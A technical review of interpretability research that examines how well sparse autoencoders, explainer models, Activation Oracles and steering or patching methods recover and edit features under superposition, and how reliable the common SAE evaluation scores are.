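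One effect of overlap is to limit the score a description can get. In the earlier example with 34 of 16,384 features active, interference limits the correlation on random text to about 0.21 for a single direction, even with a perfect description. The limit is the same for the sum of 34 directions, because adding directions increases the signal and the interference in the same proportion. So at least in this simple case, overlap is no worse for scoring whole activations than for scoring single features.

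A whole activation is also harder to read than a single direction. When the explainer receives a single direction, the correct feature has a projection of 1 and the closest other feature has one of about 0.15, so the answer is obvious. When it receives a sum of 34 directions, simple projection gives about four false detections for every true one, as in the earlier calculation. An explainer trained only on single directions has not been trained to tell the true detections from the false ones.

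### Errors in the labels, and clues in the text

Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of held-out features scored slightly higher than the labels it had learned from. Li and colleagues examined 100 of its descriptions that a judge model had rated as completely unlike Neuronpedia's. Neuronpedia's label was wrong or vague in about 44 cases, and the explainer was clearly wrong in only about 28. For example, Neuronpedia labelled one latent as technical terms about computation, but it fired on phrases such as "rather than", and the explainer correctly described it as marking contrasts.

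An explainer can still learn flaws that the SAE and its labels share. For example, if absorption stops a "starts with S" latent from activating on "short", a label based on the latent's top examples will omit that exception. An explainer trained to reproduce such labels will omit it too.

Li and colleagues also trained explainers to predict the results of experiments. In one task, the explainer predicted what a model would output if part of its activation were replaced with the activation from another prompt. Qwen3-8B's predictions of its own output matched exactly 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B's predictions of Qwen's output. Qwen3-8B still scored 59.9% when trained without the replacement activation. Most of its success therefore came from the text of the prompt, so a high score on this task is only weak evidence that an explainer can read activations.

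### New dictionaries and combined directions

As discussed in the last section, labels often don't carry over from one SAE to another because many latents have no match. An explainer that takes directions as input doesn't need a match, as long as both SAEs were trained on the same layer. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained such an explainer from Gemma 3 27B on 48,000 of the roughly 262,000 latents in one SAE. They then gave it latents from a separately trained SAE that has about 65,000.

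A judge model compared the new descriptions with Neuronpedia's. On a broad sample of latents, the descriptions agreed for 52.3% of latents from the familiar SAE and 64.4% from the new one. For latents near the start of the dictionary, which tend to be more general in this kind of SAE, agreement fell from 80.5% on the familiar SAE to 56.5% on the new one. Without training, the explainer agreed with Neuronpedia on fewer than 3% of latents from the familiar SAE.

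These latents were atypical because Meng and colleagues kept only those whose top examples shared a clear pattern and whose existing description was specific and well supported. This selection makes the labels more reliable but removes many latents that look mixed. The results show that the explainer generalizes to new latents that look clean.

Meng and colleagues also gave the explainer two directions at once, each at half strength. "Love and enthusiasm" combined with "coffee and its contexts" produced "love of coffee", and "river names" with "overflowing" produced "river overflow". These results are encouraging, but they are selected examples without a score, and a reader who saw only "love of coffee" couldn't tell whether the vector contained two features or one for that phrase.

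Two directions are also far fewer than a typical activation contains. The normal strength in these experiments was 0.2, measured relative to the activations in the explainer's prompt. With two directions, each gets 0.1, and an explainer trained and tested on single directions did almost as well at that strength as at 0.2. If 20 directions shared the total equally, each would get 0.01. At that strength, agreement on single directions fell from 52.3% to 18.9%. Increasing the total strength might help, but nobody has reported how the explainer does with 10 or 20 directions.

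Sums of known latents would be useful for testing how explainers handle the change from single features to whole activations. Researchers could add up two, five, ten or more directions, then count how many features the explainer names correctly and how many it invents. Comparing sets of nearly perpendicular directions with sets that overlap more would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from overlap and how much from the number of features.

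### Rewarding descriptions that trigger the latent

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses vague and invented descriptions by training an explainer against the target model's real activations. The explainer first learns from Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes six descriptions of each new latent, and another model writes four texts from each description. The description whose texts produce the highest activation becomes the preferred answer, and a plausible one that does worse becomes the rejected answer. Two rounds of training push the explainer towards the preferred answers.

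One of the baselines was an Activation Oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Such oracles are usually given activations from real text, so this comparison moves a tool in the opposite direction, from whole activations to single latents. These are the generative accuracies for one layer of each model:

| Source of the description | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
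|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | 20.3% | 31.2% | 29.7% |
| Neuronpedia's default label | 21.0% | 33.9% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5, using Neuronpedia's method | 38.9% | 54.5% | 35.3% |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1% | 58.4% | 53.6% |

The Activation Oracle did slightly worse than Neuronpedia's default labels on all three, and on the other layer tested for each model. Training on whole activations evidently doesn't guarantee good descriptions of single latents.

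SAEExplainer's descriptions are also more specific than Neuronpedia's. Among the tenth of latent pairs whose directions were least alike, 15.9% had Neuronpedia labels that ranked in the most similar tenth of all pairs, compared with 3.7% for SAEExplainer's descriptions. The figure would be 10% if descriptions were unrelated to directions, so Neuronpedia's labels did worse than chance.

However, the reward depends only on the strongest activation a description can produce, so it gives no credit for a weaker second meaning. It also doesn't penalise unnecessary detail. One description mentioned the programming language Dart, a particular file and several technical terms. A sentence containing all of them activated the latent more strongly than any example on record, but that doesn't show which details mattered. He and colleagues saw a related trade-off. When the explainer chose from more candidate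 descriptions, generative accuracy rose, but the descriptions became worse at predicting how the latent affects the model's output.

### Invented and missing content in descriptions of whole activations

Karvonen and colleagues introduced Activation Oracles in 2025. An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it explains. Researchers insert activations into its prompt and ask a question about them in ordinary language. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles commonly invent details or give answers too vague to disprove.

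Even a correct answer can provide little evidence about what the model was computing, because an oracle may work out the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text alone. To discourage this, Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on questions about what a model would write next in its reasoning, chosen so that the earlier text didn't reveal the answer. This training, together with activations from more layers and other changes, raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The improved oracles still frequently invented details.

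Some apparent failures come from the threshold, as they did for probes. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Its AUC, calculated from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", was 0.83, so those probabilities contained information about sycophancy that the written answers didn't show.

Repeated sampling removes many invented answers. In one task, an oracle has to name a secret word that a model has been trained not to say, and its single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per case and accepted an answer only if at least eight agreed on it. Accepted answers were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases produced one. Out of 100 cases, this method would give about 18 correct answers and one wrong one, instead of 47 correct and 53 wrong.

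An oracle's stated confidence doesn't seem to be reliable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that it doesn't reflect the uncertainty in the oracle's own activations. An oracle's failure to mention a concept also doesn't prove that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes between a concept being present in an activation and an oracle being able to describe it.

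Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, train explainers on whole activations from the start. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards the first model when the reconstruction is accurate. One might expect this to discourage false statements, since they should make the reconstruction worse.

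Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested this on four released autoencoders. They split each description into claims and had a judge model check each claim against the text that produced the activation. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. For a text about a singer's real name, one description gave several names, all wrong.

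Yet the descriptions were useful. A judge that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The reconstructing model may still be able to infer from a wrong name that the text is about a person's name, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the name is right.

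True information in a description can also go unrewarded. If activations and reconstructions both have length one, the lowest possible expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. The lowest expected error is therefore 2 with or without the description, so training does not favor it.

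Lek and colleagues changed the task so that the reconstructing model receives both the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. Describing the activation as horizontal now helps the model do this. With this training, the descriptions stayed nearly as useful, and unsupported claims increased less.

Some of these unsupported claims may describe the activation correctly. A model can represent a guess about what comes next or an association that the text never mentions, and the judge would count both as unsupported. Overlap between features could also lead to unsupported claims, because inactive features can appear active when many others are active. But language models often invent details even when working from ordinary text, and checking claims against the source text can't separate these causes.

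## What happens when a model is edited along a recovered direction

Faithful transfer also requires that editing a feature changes the model's behaviour as the reading implies, without side effects. A direction can give an accurate reading of a concept and still fail this test, even in a model small enough to analyse by hand.

### What an edit does to other features

Suppose an experimenter adds a vector v to an activation h, and the next layer reads feature j with the vector bⱼ. Since the reading is an inner product, it changes by

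⟨bⱼ, h + v⟩ − ⟨bⱼ, h⟩ = ⟨bⱼ, v⟩

A clean edit of feature i requires a vector v with ⟨bᵢ, v⟩ = 1 and ⟨bⱼ, v⟩ = 0 for every other feature j, whereas reading the feature cleanly requires a probe perpendicular to the other features' directions.

The earlier example with "cat" and "happy" shows the difference. The feature directions are a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8), and the exact probes are b_cat = (1, −0.75) and b_happy = (0, 1.25). The table shows how much each of two edits changes each reading, both when the next layer uses the exact probes and when it projects onto the feature directions.

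| Vector added | Next layer uses the exact probes | Next layer projects onto the directions |
|---|---|---|
| a_cat | cat +1, happy 0 | cat +1, happy +0.6 |
| b_cat | cat +1.56, happy −0.94 | cat +1, happy 0 |

Which vector to add to increase "cat" depends on how the rest of the network reads the activation. If the next layer uses the exact probes, adding a_cat changes only "cat", while adding b_cat also lowers "happy" by 0.6 for every unit it adds to "cat". If the next layer projects onto the feature directions instead, adding b_cat changes only "cat", and adding a_cat also changes "happy". We therefore can't choose the vector by classification accuracy, even though b_cat is a perfect cat detector.

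In the triangle, no edit is clean, for the same reason that no linear reading is. In larger layers, the side effects depend heavily on the edit's strength. In the example with 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, adding one direction to an empty activation at strength 1 typically shifts the other readings by only about 0.036. At strength 10, the typical shift is 0.36, and about 1,400 other features cross the threshold of 0.5. The effect of an error in the recovered direction also grows with strength. If the recovered direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true one, an edit of strength 10 also moves the activation 4.4 units perpendicular to the true direction.

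### Side effects in language models

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) measured such disturbances for 300 SAE latents in each of four language models. Each edit added a latent's decoder direction to the activation at the last token, at strength 1, and Duan counted how many latents in a later layer changed by more than 0.05. Because the layers in between are nonlinear, the inner-product formula holds only approximately, with bⱼ replaced by the gradient of the later latent with respect to the edited activation.

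If overlap causes side effects, latents whose directions lie close to many others should have more of them. In GPT-2 small they did, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M, the geometry of the directions barely predicted the number of disturbed latents. In that model and in Llama-3.1-8B, the best single predictor was how strongly the direction directly affects the model's output scores. Overlap therefore seems to matter in some models but not to be the general explanation. Crowding among SAE directions is also an imperfect measure of superposition, because feature splitting can produce several similar latents for one concept.

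Overlap can even make steering look easier. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest strength at which a latent raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Latents in crowded neighbourhoods tended to need less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and −0.29 in a layer of the 2B model. Their explanation is that adding one direction also moves its neighbours, some of which promote refusal too. They didn't measure side effects, so the most responsive latents may also be the least specific.

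### Good detectors that steer badly

*AxBench* tested detection and steering on the same concepts, 500 for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that fails completely on one of them scores 0. These are the averages over the four layers:

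| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe and the difference in means detected concepts equally well, but the probe's steering score was less than half that of the difference in means, and lower than the SAEs' score. This may be because a trained probe tilts away from interfering features, as b_cat does in the cat example, while the difference in means includes the concept's own direction. *AxBench* does not test this explanation.

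A second comparison changed only the choice of latent. When the researchers used labelled examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept, the SAEs' AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain much of this gap by distinguishing two kinds of latent. Input features respond to particular words in the text, and output features make particular words more likely. To find output features, they list the 20 words that a latent's direction most directly promotes, amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, and check whether one of those words becomes likely.

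One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma model fired on the word "primary". Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 promoted "hair" but didn't respond to that word in the input. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Few latents scored highly on both responding to the input and affecting the output. Latents that responded to the input were most common in early layers, and those that affected the output were most common in late ones.

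A direction that works for detecting a feature can fail for editing the model, even without superposition. For example, a latent may mark a word for later layers to process without making the model more likely to output it, even if the latent's direction is perpendicular to every other feature's.

When Arad and colleagues removed SAE latents with low output scores, the *AxBench* steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580 in the same layers. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the originally reported SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their own run without the filter already scored much higher than that, which they suggest may be due to differently sampled instructions or an unstable judge. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose latents failed the filter, which favours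 SAEs when they are compared with other methods.

The results of Jørgensen and Hansen, whose SAEs performed almost as well as LoRA, complicate this account. They also used an output score to select latents, but removing that step made little difference. Latents chosen only because their activity matched a topic label still steered well. When they kept the labels from Neuronpedia, the selected latents did better than random ones, so better labels alone don't explain the improvement. Tuning each latent's strength separately is also unlikely to explain it, because *AxBench* had already chosen a strength for each concept.

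Part of the gain may come from easier concepts, such as "baseball", since prompting also scored higher on these. Latents for broad topics may promote the same thing they detect more often than latents for word-level patterns do.

Detection scores can also miss latents that are useful for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best selection method. Latents with directions similar to a probe's steered about equally well, which would make sense if a concept had split into several latents.

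These later results narrow the gap between SAEs and the other methods that *AxBench* tested, but SAEs still don't match prompting in any of them. Developers train these models to follow instructions, which favours prompting, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a direction is correct. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for checking what a latent does than for controlling a product.

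### Editing one attribute of a sentence

Steering scores can't show whether an edit changed only the intended feature, because nobody knows what the activation should have been. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used a task for which it was possible to work out the correct activation. GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research found that the model relies on three attributes: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

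They built a supervised dictionary by averaging. The vector for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts. To change the recipient from Mary to Alex, they subtracted Mary's vector and added Alex's. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same word as it did with the activation from a prompt that really contained Alex. These edits gave precise control, and probes still recovered the other attributes correctly afterwards.

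Each SAE edit removed one latent and added another. The researchers chose the pair either by finding the swap that brought the activation closest to the target prompt's, or by finding the latents that best matched the old and new attribute values. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because an SAE with one latent for every combination of attributes could otherwise look perfect by overwriting everything at once.

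Standard SAEs gave much worse control than the supervised dictionary, even when trained on sentences from the task. Swapping more latents helped only marginally. Yet when the researchers replaced the model's activations with these SAEs' reconstructions, the model still did the task well, so the reconstructions kept the information that the edits failed to control. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did worse on both tests.

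Two newer designs, TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, came close to the supervised dictionary. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. The TopK SAEs had the advantage of being set to exactly three active latents, one for each attribute. Both designs did best when the target activation guided the choice of latents. This shows that suitable latents exist, but someone editing an ordinary model usually has neither the right number of active features nor the target activation.

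The experiment did not vary overlap, so it can't show how much of the standard SAEs' failure came from superposition. Its main value is the comparison with labelled directions, which shows that clean edits were possible in the same activations.

### A patch through an unused pathway

Even a successful edit doesn't prove that the model normally uses the edited direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for activation patching, in which researchers run a model on one prompt but replace part of its activation with the value from another. If h is the original activation, h′ the activation from the other prompt and v a direction of length one, patching along v gives

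h + ⟨h′ − h, v⟩ v

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit equals x but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so x reaches the output only through the third.

Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third unit, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output changes from 1 to 5, just as it would if the third unit were patched. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit and moves part of it into the second, which normally does nothing. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the patch seems to locate the feature in a pathway that the network doesn't use.

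The hidden units are perpendicular, so the illusion doesn't require superposition. But superposition is one reason researchers search over all directions instead of checking neurons one at a time, and this search can find misleading combinations.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the same naming task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. Patching along the direction they found in the hidden units of one MLP layer cut the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, by 47%. Patching the whole layer instead increased that preference by 8%.

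The MLP has 3,072 hidden units and 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation can't affect anything downstream. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell from 47% to 13.5%. Patching along the removed part alone had no effect. The same search in the residual stream found a direction that reversed the preference on average and flipped 75% of the answers. Further evidence about the attention heads supported this second direction, so the search method can also succeed.

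Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations normally vary partly along directions that later layers ignore, and that a patch drawing on this variation reveals a fact about the network's geometry. They also point out that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. They criticise a separate experiment on factual recall for training each direction on a single pair of facts and never testing it on others.

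The low flip rate is a fair objection to the claim that the patch made the model behave as if the names had been swapped. But the model's average odds in favour of the right name were about 33 to 1, and the patch's 47% cut in log-odds lowers them to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that an effect of this size matters when several components contribute to an answer.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for the illusion rejects good directions. In the toy network, they take a good direction, the third unit's, and remove the part that can't affect the output. Patching with the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, because the vector is short. Rescaling it to length one gives the full change to 5, but so does the same procedure applied to the misleading direction. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the good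 one keeps 20%. Either way, the test fails to identify the good direction in this network.

This weakens the toy example more than the result from GPT-2 small, where patching the whole MLP gave independent evidence that the layer doesn't normally supply the signal. Makelov and colleagues had also acknowledged that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the misleading direction the faithful one, whereas no rotation within a single component would do this in GPT-2. Researchers therefore need evidence beyond a successful patch to show that a model uses a direction. For example, they could measure the effect of patching the whole component or identify which later components read the direction.

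## Whether the usual scores can detect a failure of transfer

Outside special cases such as the naming task, nobody knows the right answer for a real model, so researchers judge sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by substitute scores. These scores are supposed to rise as the latents get closer to the model's own features. If the scores stay high when the latents are wrong, an SAE can fail on superposed features without anyone noticing.

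### Six substitute scores

Most of the common scores come from SAEBench:

- **Reconstruction** usually means explained variance.
- **Sparse probing** uses labels to pick the few latents that best indicate a concept, trains a classifier on them and reports its accuracy.
- **Automatic interpretation** is the explain-and-predict test with two language models, described earlier.
- **RAVEL** tests edits. For example, an edit might have to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people in Paris speak French. The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the target attribute and one for leaving the others alone.
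- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as texts in which all the doctors are men. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the accuracy lost to the bias comes back.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a classifier for each of several classes, such as four professions. It removes the latents that matter most to one classifier, then subtracts the average damage to the others from the damage to that one.

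None of these scores comes from a test that varies how much features overlap, so at best they can show that an SAE's latents are wrong, but not that superposition is the reason.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested reconstruction on synthetic activations made from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set it to use 20 per input, so it had the right size and sparsity. They then compared each true feature with the closest latent direction.

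When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the data were sufficient to find the feature directions.

A rough calculation shows how an SAE can reconstruct well without the right features. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions to a given vector typically accounts for about 12% of that vector's squared length. Twenty steps of Matching Pursuit with a random dictionary would therefore explain about 90% of the variance.

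In the second version of the test, some features fired on 6% of inputs and others on only three in a million. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

The low percentages partly reflect how rare most of these features were. The distribution of frequencies implies that the most common 7 to 9% of features supply 50 to 59% of all firings, and the most common 43% supply nearly 99%. The rarest half supply less than 1%, so missing them hardly affects reconstruction, though it would matter to someone looking for a rare but dangerous concept. But even perfect readings of the features that the three weaker SAEs recovered would explain less than 60% of the variance. The rest of the 71% they explained must come from latents that don't match single features.

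This recovery score measures only the directions, not when the latents fire. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, interference has a standard deviation of about 0.45. If the TopK encoder projected each activation onto the true directions and kept the 20 largest readings, about 13 of the 20 would belong to inactive features. An SAE could therefore recover 99.9% of the directions even if most of its firings were wrong.

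Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four types on the synthetic benchmark SynthSAEBench, and TopK again found the best directions. Matryoshka came last, although it had led in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own tests, which did not include TopK. The two groups measured similarity differently, so it is unclear how much of the reversal comes from training.

### SAEs with frozen parts

Without known features, one can still ask whether a score drops when part of the SAE can't learn. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with about 74,000 latents on activations from Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions:

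- In the **frozen decoder** version, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- In the **frozen encoder** version, the encoder weights stay random, while the decoder and the firing thresholds learn.
- In the **soft-frozen decoder** version, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random start must stay at or above 0.8.

Their headline result is that these baselines nearly match ordinary SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing with RAVEL. But the probing and editing figures come from different baselines. These are the full results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three training runs:

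| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The completely frozen baselines are much worse at reconstruction and clearly worse at editing. Across both models, all layers and the two SAE types in the main comparison, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on editing. With three runs each, a non-significant difference is only weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

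The frozen decoder in the table isn't entirely random either. Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the directions tend to lie along the dimensions where the activations vary most. With uniformly random directions, explained variance fell from 0.570 to 0.430, though editing performance stayed about the same.

In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, the baselines match the trained SAEs on editing partly because the trained SAEs' edits barely work there. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, since it never changes the target attribute and always preserves the others. The trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a baseline could nearly match them without changing the target attribute at all.

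For the layer in the table, the baselines' editing scores are more surprising. They may be so high partly because RAVEL trains a mask that selects which latents to copy from another prompt, rather than editing one latent at a time. With 74,000 latents available, the mask can combine directions that mean little individually into a useful edit. A high RAVEL score is therefore weak evidence that any one latent is a reliable steering direction.

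### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

The soft-frozen decoder gives the strongest editing result, so it matters whether its directions count as random. A cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn up to 37 degrees from where it started. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within 37 degrees of any of the 74,000 starting directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. They conclude that this baseline can't learn the true features and must succeed by combining nearly random directions.

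However, a latent can learn a large part of a feature without fully aligning with it. If a latent starts at u and a feature f is perpendicular to u, the latent can move to 0.8u + 0.6f. Its cosine with the feature is then 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction. The soft-frozen decoder is therefore limited in what it can learn, but it is not a random dictionary, and its encoder is unrestricted.

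Small movements of the decoder also make a large difference in practice. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a turn of up to 18 degrees, explained variance was 0.69 and the editing score was 0.68. With a frozen decoder and the same kind of start, they were 0.43 and 0.56. Allowing the 18-degree turn therefore closes more than half of the gap between a frozen decoder and a fully trained one.

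An ordinary SAE may not move much further from its starting directions than a soft-frozen one. In a JumpReLU SAE, Korznikov and colleagues found that most decoder directions were still close to their starting values after 5% of training, when explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports that a fully trained SAE on Pythia-160M still had an average cosine of 0.895 with its random start. If that is typical, the 0.8 limit barely restricts training, and we would expect the soft-frozen SAE to score like an ordinary one.

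That wouldn't mean the ordinary SAE had worked. If a latent has a cosine of 0.895 with its random starting direction, its cosine with any feature perpendicular to that start is at most about 0.45. Its direction would come mostly from initialisation, even if its encoder had learned when to fire.

Comparing SAEs trained from different random starts can help distinguish these cases. If two soft-frozen latents start in nearly perpendicular directions u and v and move as far as they can towards the same feature f, they become 0.8u + 0.6f and 0.8v + 0.6f, which have a cosine of only about 0.36. Paulo and Belrose required a cosine of at least 0.7 and still found that large SAEs shared 30 to 42% of their latents. Those latents must have moved well beyond the soft-frozen limit, so ordinary training can learn directions that this baseline can't.

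SAEs may take longer to learn directions than to learn to reconstruct their inputs. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, while the similarity between SAEs trained from different initializations kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also found that reconstruction can appear to have converged when this similarity is within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens, so longer training might have widened the gap between those SAEs and the baselines.

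In the abstract of the first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". They narrowed this conclusion in the later version, presenting the results as a criticism of the scores rather than a verdict on SAEs.

The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, but it also weakens one of their other inferences. They take the close scores of frozen and trained TopK SAEs on Gemma as a sign that TopK's success on synthetic data doesn't carry over to real models. But if the scores can't detect whether an SAE has found the true features, they can't show that TopK has failed to find them.

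### Checking the scores against known features

Chanin tested three of the scores on the 35 SynthSAEBench-trained SAEs whose directions and firings an earlier section compared. A score that measures quality should rank these SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC, which scores their directions, or F1, which scores their firings. Chanin also built a perfect oracle, an artificial SAE whose 4,096 latents exactly match the directions and strengths of the 4,096 most common features.

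The tests imitate those for language models. For sparse probing, a classifier has to detect a single feature or a logical combination of two or three. For TPP, the classes are four sibling features from the benchmark's hierarchy. For SCR, one feature is the target and another is the misleading cue. The table shows rank correlations across the 35 trained SAEs, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse:

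| Score | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 (standard) | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 (standard) | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

**Sparse probing** tracks the quality of the directions fairly well. Its main weakness is that it saturates. Accuracy with 16 latents was nearly perfect, which leaves little room to separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. On logical combinations, which are harder, its correlation with MCC was above 0.8.

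The classifier's score is less informative about whether latents fire at the right times. The classifier learns its own threshold for each latent, so it can ignore weak firings when the feature is absent, which someone reading the latent directly would take as signs of the feature. Interference often causes such firings, so a score that ignores them will miss much of the damage.

**TPP** at its standard setting does not correlate with MCC. It even correlated better, at 0.42, when the classes were features for which the SAEs had no latents. Chanin suggests that TPP measures some kind of mixing between features rather than SAE quality.

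**SCR** looks acceptable at its standard setting, but it ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This is probably partly because SCR removes a fixed number of latents. The oracle represents a simple cue with one latent, so when SCR removes ten, the other nine must belong to other features. An SAE that spreads the cue over ten latents would lose fewer latents that represent other features. This problem should get worse as SCR removes more latents, and SCR's correlation with MCC does turn negative at 50 or more.

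SCR's correlation with MCC was also inconsistent when the synthetic data changed. It was 0.90 when firing strengths varied more and −0.10 when features fired 1.5 times as often. Each of these tests used only five trained SAEs, so the exact values are unreliable.

Chanin found a similar problem in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, by measuring four SAEs repeatedly during training. TPP and SCR scores computed by removing 500 latents both fell as training went on, as though the SAEs were getting worse. At the standard setting, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either score.

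This affects earlier conclusions about which SAEs are best. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page lists TPP, SCR, RAVEL and absorption as the tests on which Matryoshka SAEs come first. Half of those wins disappear if TPP and SCR are excluded. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cited Matryoshka's strong SAEBench results as a sign that their synthetic benchmark matches real models, which makes that evidence weaker too.

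### Interpretation and editing without ground truth

People want a latent to have a correct meaning and a predictable effect, and automatic interpretation and RAVEL come closest to measuring these. They are also the two scores that Chanin couldn't check against known features, because SynthSAEBench consists only of vectors. Automatic interpretation requires texts to describe, and RAVEL requires a language model to edit.

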